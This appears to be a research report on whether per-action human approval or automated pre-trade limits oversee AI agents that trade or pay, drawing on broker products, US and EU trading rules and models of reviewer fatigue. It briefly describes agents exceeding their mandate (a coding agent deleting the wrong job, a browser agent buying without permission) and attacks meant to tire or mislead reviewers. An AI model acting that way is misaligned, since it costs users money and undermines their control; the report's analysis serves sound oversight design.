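# Human approval of each action as oversight of AI agents in markets

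## Approval gates, trading limits and what would count as oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order or paying a bill. In 2026 brokers began letting these agents trade for ordinary customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that at the end of September the US broker Robinhood opened a trading agent to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts produced all of that activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day.

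A common safeguard for AI agents is per-action approval, in which a person accepts or refuses each proposed action before the agent can take it. Firms that trade by algorithm work under pre-trade controls, which are automated checks on orders before they reach a trading venue. These controls rely on the judgement of whoever set the limits earlier, while approval relies on someone's judgement at the moment of action. It remains an open question which combination of the two constrains an agent that can spend or trade.

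An AI agent's mistakes are harder to undo in some transactions than in others. A Robinhood customer can tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The customer can usually sell unwanted shares again, at some loss. Robinhood (2026) also launched a virtual credit card for agents in May, and one of its sample instructions is to buy a highly rated dog toy for no more than $30. The customer can often return the toy. But suppose an agent in a small firm's accounts office reads suppliers' invoices, matches each to a purchase order and schedules the payment. If it pays a fraudster, the money is much harder to get back.

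### One order under two kinds of control

Suppose a customer has put $10,000 into an agent's account and asks for $200 of a fund that trades near $100 a share. The agent adds a zero by mistake and drafts a $2,000 order for twenty shares at a limit price of $100, the most the customer would pay per share.

Under per-action approval, the draft goes to a person. At Interactive Brokers, another large US broker, it appears in a tab of the trading platform called AI Instructions. The customer reviews, edits or discards it there, and only an approved instruction becomes a live order (Praissman, 2026, *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*). The customer essentially sees an order ticket. One sample prompt in Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* has the agent show the account, the side (buy or sell), the quantity, the order type, the limit price, the estimated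 value and the available cash. For the mistaken order, all of those fields would be accurate. To spot the mistake, the customer would have to remember the original request for $200 or find it further up the chat.

Praissman mentions no deadline for the review, so the draft presumably waits until the customer gets to it. The market moves in the meantime. The limit price caps what the customer pays, but it doesn't protect them from buying for a reason that no longer holds. One click then sends the order to the market, and once it fills, the customer can undo it only by selling at whatever price is then on offer.

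The same order also has to pass the broker's pre-trade controls, which the law requires of US brokers with market access (the ability to send orders to a trading venue). *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the main comparisons. The table applies these to the $2,000 order, using invented limits, and adds the kind of per-trade limit that Robinhood customers can set for an agent.

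| Check | What the system compares | Result for the $2,000 order | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit threshold | The customer's total trading against a ceiling of $10,000 | Passes | The broker |
| Price | The $100 limit price against the recent market price | Passes | The broker |
| Size | Twenty shares against a maximum of 5,000 | Passes | The broker |
| Duplicates | The order against others from the last few minutes | Passes | The broker |
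| Restricted securities | The fund against a list that the customer may not trade | Passes | The broker |
| Agent's per-trade limit | $2,000 against a ceiling of $500 | Stopped | The customer |

All of the broker's checks let the mistake through, because $2,000 is an ordinary amount for this account and the system has no record of the request for $200. The checks are still working as the rule intends. SEC staff describe the financial controls as a way to limit the broker's exposure, and they weren't designed to prevent a customer's unwanted purchase.

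The agent could instead get the amount right but, stuck in a loop, send the $200 order four hundred times, for $80,000 in all. A duplicate check can stop the second order, and if it doesn't, the credit threshold stops every order after the fiftieth. A person asked to approve each order might also reject the second, but whether people do so is an empirical question.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and kill switches

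A hard block is a limit that stops an order and that the trader cannot override. A soft block is a warning that stops an order until the trader chooses to continue. Whether a limit is hard depends on who is trying to override it. The broker's credit threshold is hard for both the agent and the customer. The SEC staff wrote that only the broker providing the access may adjust it during the day, and that the broker may not delegate that power, even to an affiliated firm. The spending limit on Robinhood's agent card is hard only for the agent, because the customer can change it. An agent that reaches the limit can still ask the customer to raise it.

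A warning can also be weaker than a soft block. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that lets an outside agent simulate an order and receive pre-trade warnings, and a separate tool for placing the order. As the list describes them, the warnings go to the agent, and it can place the order without waiting for anyone.

A kill switch immediately cancels all of a system's open orders or stops it from acting. The products on sale mostly offer a way to stop the agent. A Robinhood customer can disconnect an agent with a tap, and an Interactive Brokers client can revoke an agent's access, but Interactive Brokers warns that this does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees who tested the company's own agent, pausing the agent prevents new instructions but likewise leaves submitted orders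 in place. Users may therefore still have to cancel orders by hand after stopping an agent.

Human reviewers can approve actions without checking them properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of a coding agent who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it adequately, can affect even the first request. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but there is no obvious reason why they would reduce automation bias. An attacker could exploit either. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers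 out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### A test of oversight

A control gives real oversight if it has the information to recognise a bad action, the attention (or, for a machine, the computation) to use that information, the power to stop the action in time, and a measurable effect on what happens.

An approver can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. A clerk who approves invoice payments may see the supplier's name and the amount but not that the supplier's bank details changed last week, however careful the clerk is. Frequent requests can also exhaust an approver's attention. Robinhood's employee terms allowed automations to run as often as once a minute, so an automation that proposed one trade per run would generate 390 approval requests in a regular US trading session of six and a half hours. An approver may also lack power. Robinhood notifies customers whenever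 an agent makes a trade, but a customer who sees from the notification that the trade was a mistake can at best prevent the next one, because the trade has already happened.

Legal texts tend to focus on the power to intervene. Bengio and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that humans be able to disregard and override a high-risk system's outputs. Someone who can override a system but cannot tell when to do so meets only one of the four conditions for oversight.

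The effect condition is the hardest to test, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the control. Counting refusals is not enough, since a reviewer who never refuses anything may still correct quantities before approving, and a limit that never triggers may still work by keeping everyone's trading well inside it. A control can also stop many orders and change nothing, if those orders come back in smaller pieces a minute later.

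None of this favours people or machines. The credit threshold in the example above has plenty of computation and acts in time, but it lacks the information to spot a slipped digit. The customer has that information but may not be paying attention.

### Consent and responsibility

An approval click can do two other jobs, and it can do both well while providing no oversight at all.

One purpose of approval is to record that the account holder authorised the action, which matters when a customer later disputes a charge. But agents can exceed the scope of what the user agreed to. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. An invoice agent told to pay "the Miller bill" could make the same mistake if there are two Millers. A mandate, a signed record of what an agent may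 buy or pay for and within what limits, is meant to set that scope in advance. It can prove that the customer agreed to a purchase, but not that the purchase was sensible.

Approval's other purpose is to settle who bears the loss. Under Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers assume all risk for orders that their agent places, and Interactive Brokers holds clients responsible for every order their account submits. Neither broker limits this to trades that the customer approved, so the approval step does little under these terms to determine who is responsible, though it would presumably help the broker in a dispute. It is uncertain how far such terms would hold up, and Roberts calls it unclear where legal liability would fall when an agent's trade goes wrong.

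Interactive Brokers also uses approval as a qualification for trading without it. Its Autonomous Trading service, which Interactive Brokers (2026) announced on 21 October, lets an agent trade without confirming each order, inside a separate partition that holds only the cash the client moves there. To qualify, a client must execute at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode where the client approves each order. A client can qualify by clicking through all ten without studying them. Discarded drafts do not count towards the ten, so a client who refuses bad proposals qualifies more slowly. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval as an agent demonstrates reliability, but a count of executed trades is weak evidence of reliability.

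### Where agent products ask for confirmation

Most products ask for confirmation just before money moves, but they enforce it in different ways. In Interactive Brokers' standard mode, an agent can only write an instruction, which the broker's system does not treat as an order. As recently as August this was the only mode available, and the company promised in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that instructions would never become orders automatically. Robinhood's own agent requires approval for trades by default, but the customer can switch this off. For purchases on Robinhood's agent card, the customer has to opt into approval. Outside agents connected to a Robinhood account can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them to.

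In browsers, whether an agent pauses for approval often depends on the model itself. Google's Chrome requires confirmation before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and 9to5Google, a technology news site, describes this as a deterministic check against a list. Before a purchase, however, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or hand over the last step. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without the user's permission. An approval gate that depends on the model to trigger it is weaker than one the agent cannot bypass, even if the two look identical on screen.

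According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email (a "watch mode"), and refused high-risk tasks. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, kept these safeguards, and AARP reported that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers, which would rule out much of the invoice agent's work. The software vendor Spur writes that OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which asks before making bookings or payments.

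Developer tools let whoever builds the agent decide where to place approval gates. LangChain's framework lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can require a simple confirmation or return control to a person, who may change the details before anything runs. Anthropic's Claude Code requires approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files. In its auto mode, a separate AI model accepts or blocks proposed actions in place of a person.

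Singapore's model framework for AI governance lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-set boundaries. The $2,000 share order might not need approval under this framework unless the customer had set a boundary below that amount.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Rules and product documents describe what a control is supposed to do. They usually show who can change a limit, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone has set it sensibly. Theoretical models show what follows if reviewers have limited attention, and the reliability of their conclusions depends on how accurately they describe reviewers.

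Experiments come closest to measuring oversight directly, because the experimenter plants the harmful actions and so knows how many there were. The experimenter can then compute a detection rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or an automated check stops, and a rate of false refusals, which are harmless actions that it stops. Experiments lack realism, however, because participants rarely risk their own money.

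Usage records have realism and lack the denominator. Let *b* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless actions refused. The approval rate is then

1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*

If one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 99% of requests. A reviewer who catches nothing and refuses one harmless action in a hundred (*d* = 0, *f* = 0.01) approves 99.01%. A high approval rate can therefore occur with excellent oversight or with none, and telling them apart requires a separate estimate of *b*.

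Accident reports explain in detail how an error got past the people and systems meant to stop it, but they give little indication of how often this happens, because errors that are caught seldom lead to a report. Inspections and enforcement cases show whether firms' limits exist and work as the firms claim, though inspectors do not pick firms at random. Trials of AI agents show what particular models do with money and tools under particular limits. These trials provide the most direct evidence on agents, but that evidence also goes out of date fastest. The models Robinhood offered in September, for example, will not be the ones its customers use in a year.

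## What regulators require of firms that trade by algorithm

In the US and the EU, a firm whose algorithms send orders to a market must run automated checks on each order before sending it, even if a person has approved it. The rules still rely heavily on people, mostly to decide in advance which orders the system will refuse.

### Why the US requires automated checks

Before 2010, some US brokers let clients trade under the broker's identifier without looking at the orders, which went straight to the exchange. Under "unfiltered" or "naked" access, the orders went through no pre-trade checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the November 2010 release that adopted Rule 15c3-5, cites a report that naked access made up 38% of the average daily volume of the US stock market. A brokerage that commented on the proposal gave a range of 10% to 38%, so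 the true share is uncertain. The broker was legally responsible for all the trading but might not know it was happening. Some brokers relied on their clients' assurances that the clients had their own controls.

Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. In the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm repeatedly sends orders averaging 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person would need more than 33 hours to approve those orders at one per second.

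Smaller versions of this had already happened. The SEC cites reports that Google's shares fell by as much as 93% on 30 September 2008 because a single market participant sent erroneous orders. A year later the broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

The SEC concluded that effective financial risk controls had to be automated and applied before the trade. In a workaround called "chase and cancel", the broker lets a bad order through and immediately sends a cancellation. SEC staff later rejected this because the order might execute before the cancellation arrives.

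### What the US rule requires

Rule 15c3-5 requires a credit threshold for each client and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. Both apply to orders entered, whether or not they have executed. Goldman Sachs asked the SEC to count only executed orders, but the SEC refused because a client can build up exposure very quickly by entering orders. But for strategies in which few orders execute, the SEC lets a broker count orders at a discount, using a model of how likely they are to execute, if the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy.

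A broker can also divide the threshold among trading venues. If a client has a $1 million limit and access to five venues, the broker may allow $200,000 at each. The broker may not then raise the limit at one venue on the grounds that the client hasn't used the others.

The broker must also reject orders whose price, size or similarity to other recent orders suggests a mistake. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would not detect the mistake, but comparing the order's price with the market price would.

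Other checks enforce trading rules, for example by blocking orders during a trading halt. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of executed trades.

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but sets no dollar amounts. The SEC expected a broker's check for duplicate orders to be more tolerant for a high-frequency trader than for an individual investor. SEC staff wrote that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment", and that a broker should be prepared to show how its choice meaningfully limits exposure. This flexibility seems unavoidable because brokers' clients differ so much, but it also means that a broker can have every required check and still set thresholds too high to meaningfully limit exposure.

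The broker must keep all of these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC reasoned that a client in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself". A broker may use software from an exchange or another outside supplier, as long as the supplier is independent of the client and only the broker can adjust the settings. It may also assign some regulatory checks to a client that is a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but it must keep the financial checks. A Robinhood customer's own spending limit for an agent therefore can't replace any of Robinhood's required controls.

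Several commenters wanted a narrower rule, arguing that ordinary brokerage was less risky than naked access. The SEC still applied the rule to all market access because computer malfunctions and typing errors can occur under any arrangement. A rule limited to naked access would have done little about AI agents in retail accounts, whose orders go through the broker's own systems.

Human approval has almost no effect on these obligations. SEC staff wrote that the controls cover all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them. Manual checks are enough only when the whole process is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If an electronic system helps execute the order, the broker needs automated checks.

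### The European rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, comes under the title *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, appropriate trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. It is more specific than the US rule about which checks a firm must run before an order reaches a venue:

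- Price collars block or cancel orders priced outside set bounds, both order by order and over a period of time.
- Maximum order values and maximum order volumes stop orders that are unusually large in money or in number of shares.
- Message limits cap how many times a firm can submit, change or cancel orders.
- Throttles on repeated execution count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

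As in the US, a firm must count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. RTS 6 likewise lets the firm set those limits, but the firm must consider factors such as its capital, strategy and experience with algorithmic trading.

Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. To use it, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Disconnecting an AI agent at Robinhood or Interactive Brokers does less, because orders the agent has already submitted can stay open.

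While a firm is trading, its staff must watch for signs of disorderly trading, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At the SEC's rate of 1,000 orders a second and its average order size, a faulty algorithm could enter 5,000 orders worth a total of $30 million in that time. Monitoring can limit how long a failure lasts, but it is too slow to replace checks on each order.

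Much of RTS 6 covers what a firm must do before an algorithm trades. The firm has to test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and show, among other things, that it behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. Stress tests run the firm's systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Every year, the risk management function reviews the firm's algorithms and controls and writes a validation report. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it.

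### When a person approves the algorithm's order

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". This gives a firm some support if it argues that it doesn't trade by algorithm because a trader has to approve each order.

In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines even one parameter of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, for any purpose beyond routing the order or processing it after the trade. ESMA acknowledges that some firms require a trader to authorise orders, singly or in batches, before they go to a venue, but this authorisation doesn't change the classification.

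If an AI agent at an investment firm drafts an order for twenty shares at $100 and a trader clicks "approve", the firm meets the definition of algorithmic trading. This is true even if the trader first changes the quantity to ten, because the agent still chose the price. The firm would fall outside the definition if the agent only told the trader that the share looked cheap, and the trader then decided whether to buy, chose the quantity and price, and executed the order without an algorithm.

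Human involvement can still reduce some obligations. RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements if the algorithm only makes investment decisions and people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. Clicking to release an order into an electronic trading system presumably doesn't count as non-automated execution. ESMA also expects firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, based on the general rules on the organisation of investment firms.

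It is less clear how this applies to a retail customer with an AI agent, since RTS 6 regulates firms. ESMA writes that if one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another participant executes it, the second is engaged in algorithmic trading. A broad reading of this would cover a broker that executes orders from its customers' agents. But ESMA's example involves two firms, and a supervisor might not extend it to an individual with an AI agent.

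The rules are clearer for direct electronic access, in which clients send orders to a venue using the broker's trading code. The broker must apply its own limits to every such order, separately from any controls the client has, and only the broker may set or change those limits. If the client isn't a regulated investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

The briefing does not amend RTS 6. ESMA (2026) announced the briefing as a nonbinding tool that complements the existing requirements. National supervisors are likely to use it when they inspect firms, but a firm could still argue for a different reading of the law.

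### How ESMA wants firms to set their blocks

ESMA wrote the briefing partly in response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. The crash also led ESMA to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. It found that most firms had such controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust.

RTS 6 requires firms to block or cancel orders that break set conditions. ESMA interprets this as making hard blocks mandatory, while soft blocks are only "strongly recommended". A trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the algorithm so that nobody can enter a larger order.

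Soft blocks should trigger at lower thresholds than hard blocks. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some active input, such as retyping the order's details. Monitoring staff should also see these warnings, and repeated warnings should prompt them to look for unusual trading.

Per-action approval of an AI agent is similar to a soft block that triggers on every order and takes one click to override. ESMA's version interrupts people less often but requires them to enter the details again when it does. This seems like a better use of a reviewer's attention, although ESMA offers no data on how many more mistakes traders catch this way. It also works only if the warning goes to a person, since an AI agent could re-enter the details itself.

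Trading algorithms often divide a large "parent" order into many "child" orders to avoid moving the price, and each child can be well within a limit that the parent exceeds. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child. It also expects firms to keep checking the children's combined total, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending child orders after it has finished the parent order.

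Firms are supposed to base their limits on quantitative data and record their reasoning. They should test the controls before deployment, after major changes and after any incident that suggests the controls have failed. They should also track how often each control triggers and use the figures when they revise the limits.

### Five mistaken orders

Suppose a broker sets the limits below for a $10,000 customer account that an AI agent trades. The numbers are invented, but the daily credit threshold follows the US rule, and the other controls follow RTS 6 and ESMA's briefing.

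| Control | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a buy order | 2% above the market | 5% above the market |
| Order value, including parent orders | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Order volume, including parent orders | 250 shares | 500 shares |
| Combined value of child orders | None | Value of the parent order |
| Messages to the venue | None | 60 a minute |
| Repeated executions | None | 20, then the strategy is switched off |
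| Value of all orders entered that day | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The agent then drafts five mistaken orders on the same day and sends any child orders one minute apart. The fund in the example trades at $100.

| Order | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shares at $100 | Wrong fund, with a similar name | Passes every check |
| 20 shares at $100 | Extra zero; the customer wanted 2 | Soft block on value |
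| 10 shares at $40 in a company trading at $10 | Price and quantity swapped; the customer wanted 40 shares at $10 | Hard block on price |
| 60 shares at $100, in five child orders of 12 | Extra zero; the customer wanted 6 | Hard block on the parent order's value |
| 10 shares at $100, in five child orders of 2 | The agent keeps sending child orders after the fifth | Hard block on the sixth child order |

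The first order gets through because its price and size are normal. A lower limit would catch it only by also stopping most of the orders the customer wants. Only someone who knows which fund the customer asked for could catch this mistake, and they would have to notice the difference between two similar names.

The second order depends on how the customer responds to the warning. If they have to retype the quantity, they may realise that they wanted two shares and correct it. If they do, the day's orders total $400.

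Without a check on the parent order, the fourth mistake would have gone through in full. Each child order is worth $1,200, below even the soft limit, and the $6,000 total would have been within the credit threshold.

The fifth order shows why it's useful to have several limits for the same failure. The check on combined value stops the agent after it has bought the $1,000 of shares that the customer wanted. Without that check, the throttle would have stopped the agent after 20 child orders, at $4,000. Without either, the credit threshold would have stopped it after 48, at $9,600, though the soft block at $8,000 might have alerted someone sooner. Any of these limits contains the loss, but only the first stops the agent at the amount the customer asked for, because it compares the child orders with the customer's order rather than with a general ceiling.

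Stricter limits would stop more mistakes, but also more legitimate trades. Lowering the hard limit on order value to $500 would block both the order with the extra zero and the $1,000 purchase that the customer wanted. The broker has to decide how much inconvenience to impose on its customers, and neither set of rules gives a formula for this.

### Where the rules require human judgement

ESMA expects a firm's trading, risk management and compliance functions to set and review the limits together, with support from IT. The traders know what the strategy needs, and the risk and compliance staff have less reason to want the limits high. Traders may not loosen a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has reviewed the limits behind it.

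A person designated by senior management must authorise each algorithm before it goes live and after any substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and trading venues the algorithm may use, the positions it may hold, and the price, value and number of its orders. Under RTS 6, these initial limits are meant to be cautious, because an algorithm that passed its tests may behave differently with real orders.

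The trader in charge of the algorithm then monitors its trading, as does an independent risk function with the authority to challenge the trader. ESMA specifies that the head of the trading desk is not independent enough for this second role. Staff also have to decide how to respond to alerts, and whether to switch an algorithm back on after a throttle has stopped it. If they restart it without finding the cause, a faulty strategy gets another full set of runs before the throttle stops it again.

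The closest equivalent to per-action approval is an exception for blocked orders. RTS 6 lets a firm override its controls to send a blocked order, but only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader can't lift the block alone. Under the US rule, SEC staff similarly allow a broker to change a client's credit threshold after the client has reached it, if the change is appropriate and the broker documents its reasons.

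Someone who reviews a blocked order knows that something about it is unusual, and probably sees few such orders. Approving all of an AI agent's orders means looking at mostly routine ones, with no hint about which deserve attention. The European exception also separates the reviewer from the person who wants the trade, whereas the user of a retail agent is usually both.

Finally, European firms must check each year whether they comply with each article of RTS 6, and record the results. In the US, the broker reviews its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule. Certification gives the chief executive a reason to care about the limits, but in both systems the firm is largely assessing itself.

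The rules have people make a small number of decisions that each apply to many orders. These people have time to look at data and test alternatives, unlike an approver facing a queue of orders. But a mistake in one of these decisions also applies to many orders, rather than to a single trade. For example, a misplaced zero in a limit can leave an account unprotected until somebody notices.

### AI in the trading rules

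Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA's briefing mostly applies their existing requirements to it. Under the briefing, supervisors should look at how a firm's annual self-assessment covers its use of AI. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This may be hard for a firm whose agent is built on a large language model, depending on how detailed an explanation supervisors accept.

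ESMA treats retraining or modifying a machine learning component as a change that may call for new tests, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys, and it must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. If a firm's agent runs on another company's model and that company updates the model, the firm would presumably have to find out what changed and might have to test the agent again.

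Some firms use AI to generate trading signals and conventional software to place the orders, often with no human involvement in between. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when they design their pre-trade controls, and it explicitly includes signals from generative AI. Orders based on AI signals pass through the same kinds of limits as other orders, but a firm may need to set those limits differently if the source of its signals is less predictable.

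The EU AI Act adds little here. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The Act's requirement that humans be able to override high-risk systems therefore doesn't cover such trading. An AI system that interacts directly with people may still have to meet transparency requirements.

### Regulators on agents that trade

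US regulators have so far relied on their existing rules. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January 2026, describes the AI agents that US brokers were beginning to explore. Its author, Ruppert, is an executive at FINRA, the industry body that oversees those brokers. The agents include "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, generate strategies and execute transactions with varying levels of human oversight. The risks he names include agents that act without human approval and agents that exceed the authority the user meant to give them. The statement creates no new requirements, and FINRA reminds firms that its technology-neutral rules and the securities laws continue to apply.

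FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms consider where to have a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. Firms can therefore choose between having a person approve each order and relying on limits, as long as they also meet Rule 15c3-5.

Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported in June that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee had asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view of agentic trading on retail platforms. Their concerns included brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. Rule 15c3-5 places duties on brokers but not on developers.

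Regulators elsewhere are writing guidance specifically about agents. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans principles-based guidance that preserves human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow, according to *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026). In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This audience is wider than that of Rule 15c3-5 or RTS 6, and it could include companies that supply a trading agent but never handle the customer's order.

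## Models of a reviewer with limited attention

A reviewer who approves each action has to make many quick decisions, unlike the people who set trading limits. How well approval protects people depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer catches and still catches as requests accumulate.

### What an approval rate reveals

Suppose an agent proposes *N* actions, of which a share *p* is harmful (the first section called this share *b*). With a detection rate of *d*, the number of harmful actions that pass is

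*N* · *p* · (1 − *d*)

The approval rate from the first section, with *f* again the share of harmless actions refused, is equivalent to

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)

The table compares two reviewers who each see 10,000 actions, with *p* = 1% and *f* = 2%. One catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate for paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other is hypothetical and catches 90%.

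| | *d* = 13.6% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 14 | 90 |
| Harmful actions passed | 86 | 10 |
| Harmless actions refused | 198 | 198 |
| Approval rate | 97.9% | 97.1% |

The weaker reviewer lets through more than eight times as many harmful actions but approves only 0.8 percentage points more requests. With *f* fixed, better detection can lower the approval rate by at most *p*, which is one percentage point here. A small difference in *f* can hide even a drop that large, as in the first section's example.

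### Average losses and worst days

If a harmful action costs *L* on average, the expected loss under approval is *N* · *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L*. A daily cap on the value of orders instead limits how much the agent can spend before it has to stop, whether its orders are good or bad.

Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a day, each for $100, from an account holding $10,000 in cash. One purchase in a hundred is a mistake that loses $50.

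| Control | Expected loss per day | Most the agent can lose in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $10,000 |
| Approval, *d* = 13.6% | $8.64 | $10,000 |
| Approval, *d* = 90% | $1.00 | $10,000 |
| Daily cap of $2,500 | $10.00 | $2,500 |
| Daily cap and approval, *d* = 90% | $1.00 | $2,500 |

A good reviewer makes the worst day unlikely but doesn't reduce the loss when it happens, because one missed order for $10,000 is enough to cause it. If a malfunctioning agent proposes ten different harmful orders, and the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten is only 35%. The cap limits the loss on any one day but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, so an agent that loses $2,500 a day can still empty the account in four days if nobody notices.

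The cap limits losses in this example because the agent pays for its purchases in full and a share can't fall below zero. A cap on order value fails to bound losses in several other cases:

- **Leverage.** An agent puts down a $500 deposit to control $5,000 of futures. If the cap counts only the deposit, a 20% fall costs $1,000, twice the amount counted.
- **Sold options.** An agent sells someone the right to buy 100 shares at $110 each, and receives $200. If the share price rises to $150, the customer loses $3,800 after counting the $200. The share price has no ceiling, so neither does the loss.
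- **Sales of existing holdings.** A cap on purchases doesn't prevent the agent from selling everything the customer owns at a bad price.

A broker can restore the bound by capping the largest possible loss instead of the order value, or by not letting agents trade these products.

Caps also refuse good trades. Suppose that on one day in ten the customer wants 40 purchases rather than 20. Over ten days the $2,500 cap refuses 15 of the 220 purchases, a false refusal rate of 6.8%, compared with the reviewer's 2%. The customer loses whatever those 15 trades would have earned. All of the refusals fall on the busiest day, when trading may matter most.

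### A reviewer who gets tired

So far *d* has been constant. In practice it may depend on how much the reviewer has already had to read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of actions the reviewer has already handled and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If the capacity is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The share caught falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65, then stays at 20%. The formula does not account for the effect of rest on the reviewer.

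Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 of them "safe", 52 "approval" and 31 "blocked" by hand, and the last two groups count as dangerous in the model. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. By moving the threshold, Turan could find what share of actions to send to the reviewer so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

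| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions passed at that share | Dangerous actions passed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer does worse because each extra request makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. If an action has a chance *q* of being dangerous, sending it prevents *q* · *r*(*ℓ*) misses on average. Past the reviewer's capacity, it also lowers reliability by 0.02 for every later action until reliability reaches its floor. Suppose reliability is 0.6 and ten dangerous actions will arrive before it reaches the floor. The extra request then causes 0.2 misses on average, so sending it reduces total misses only if *q* is more than one in three.

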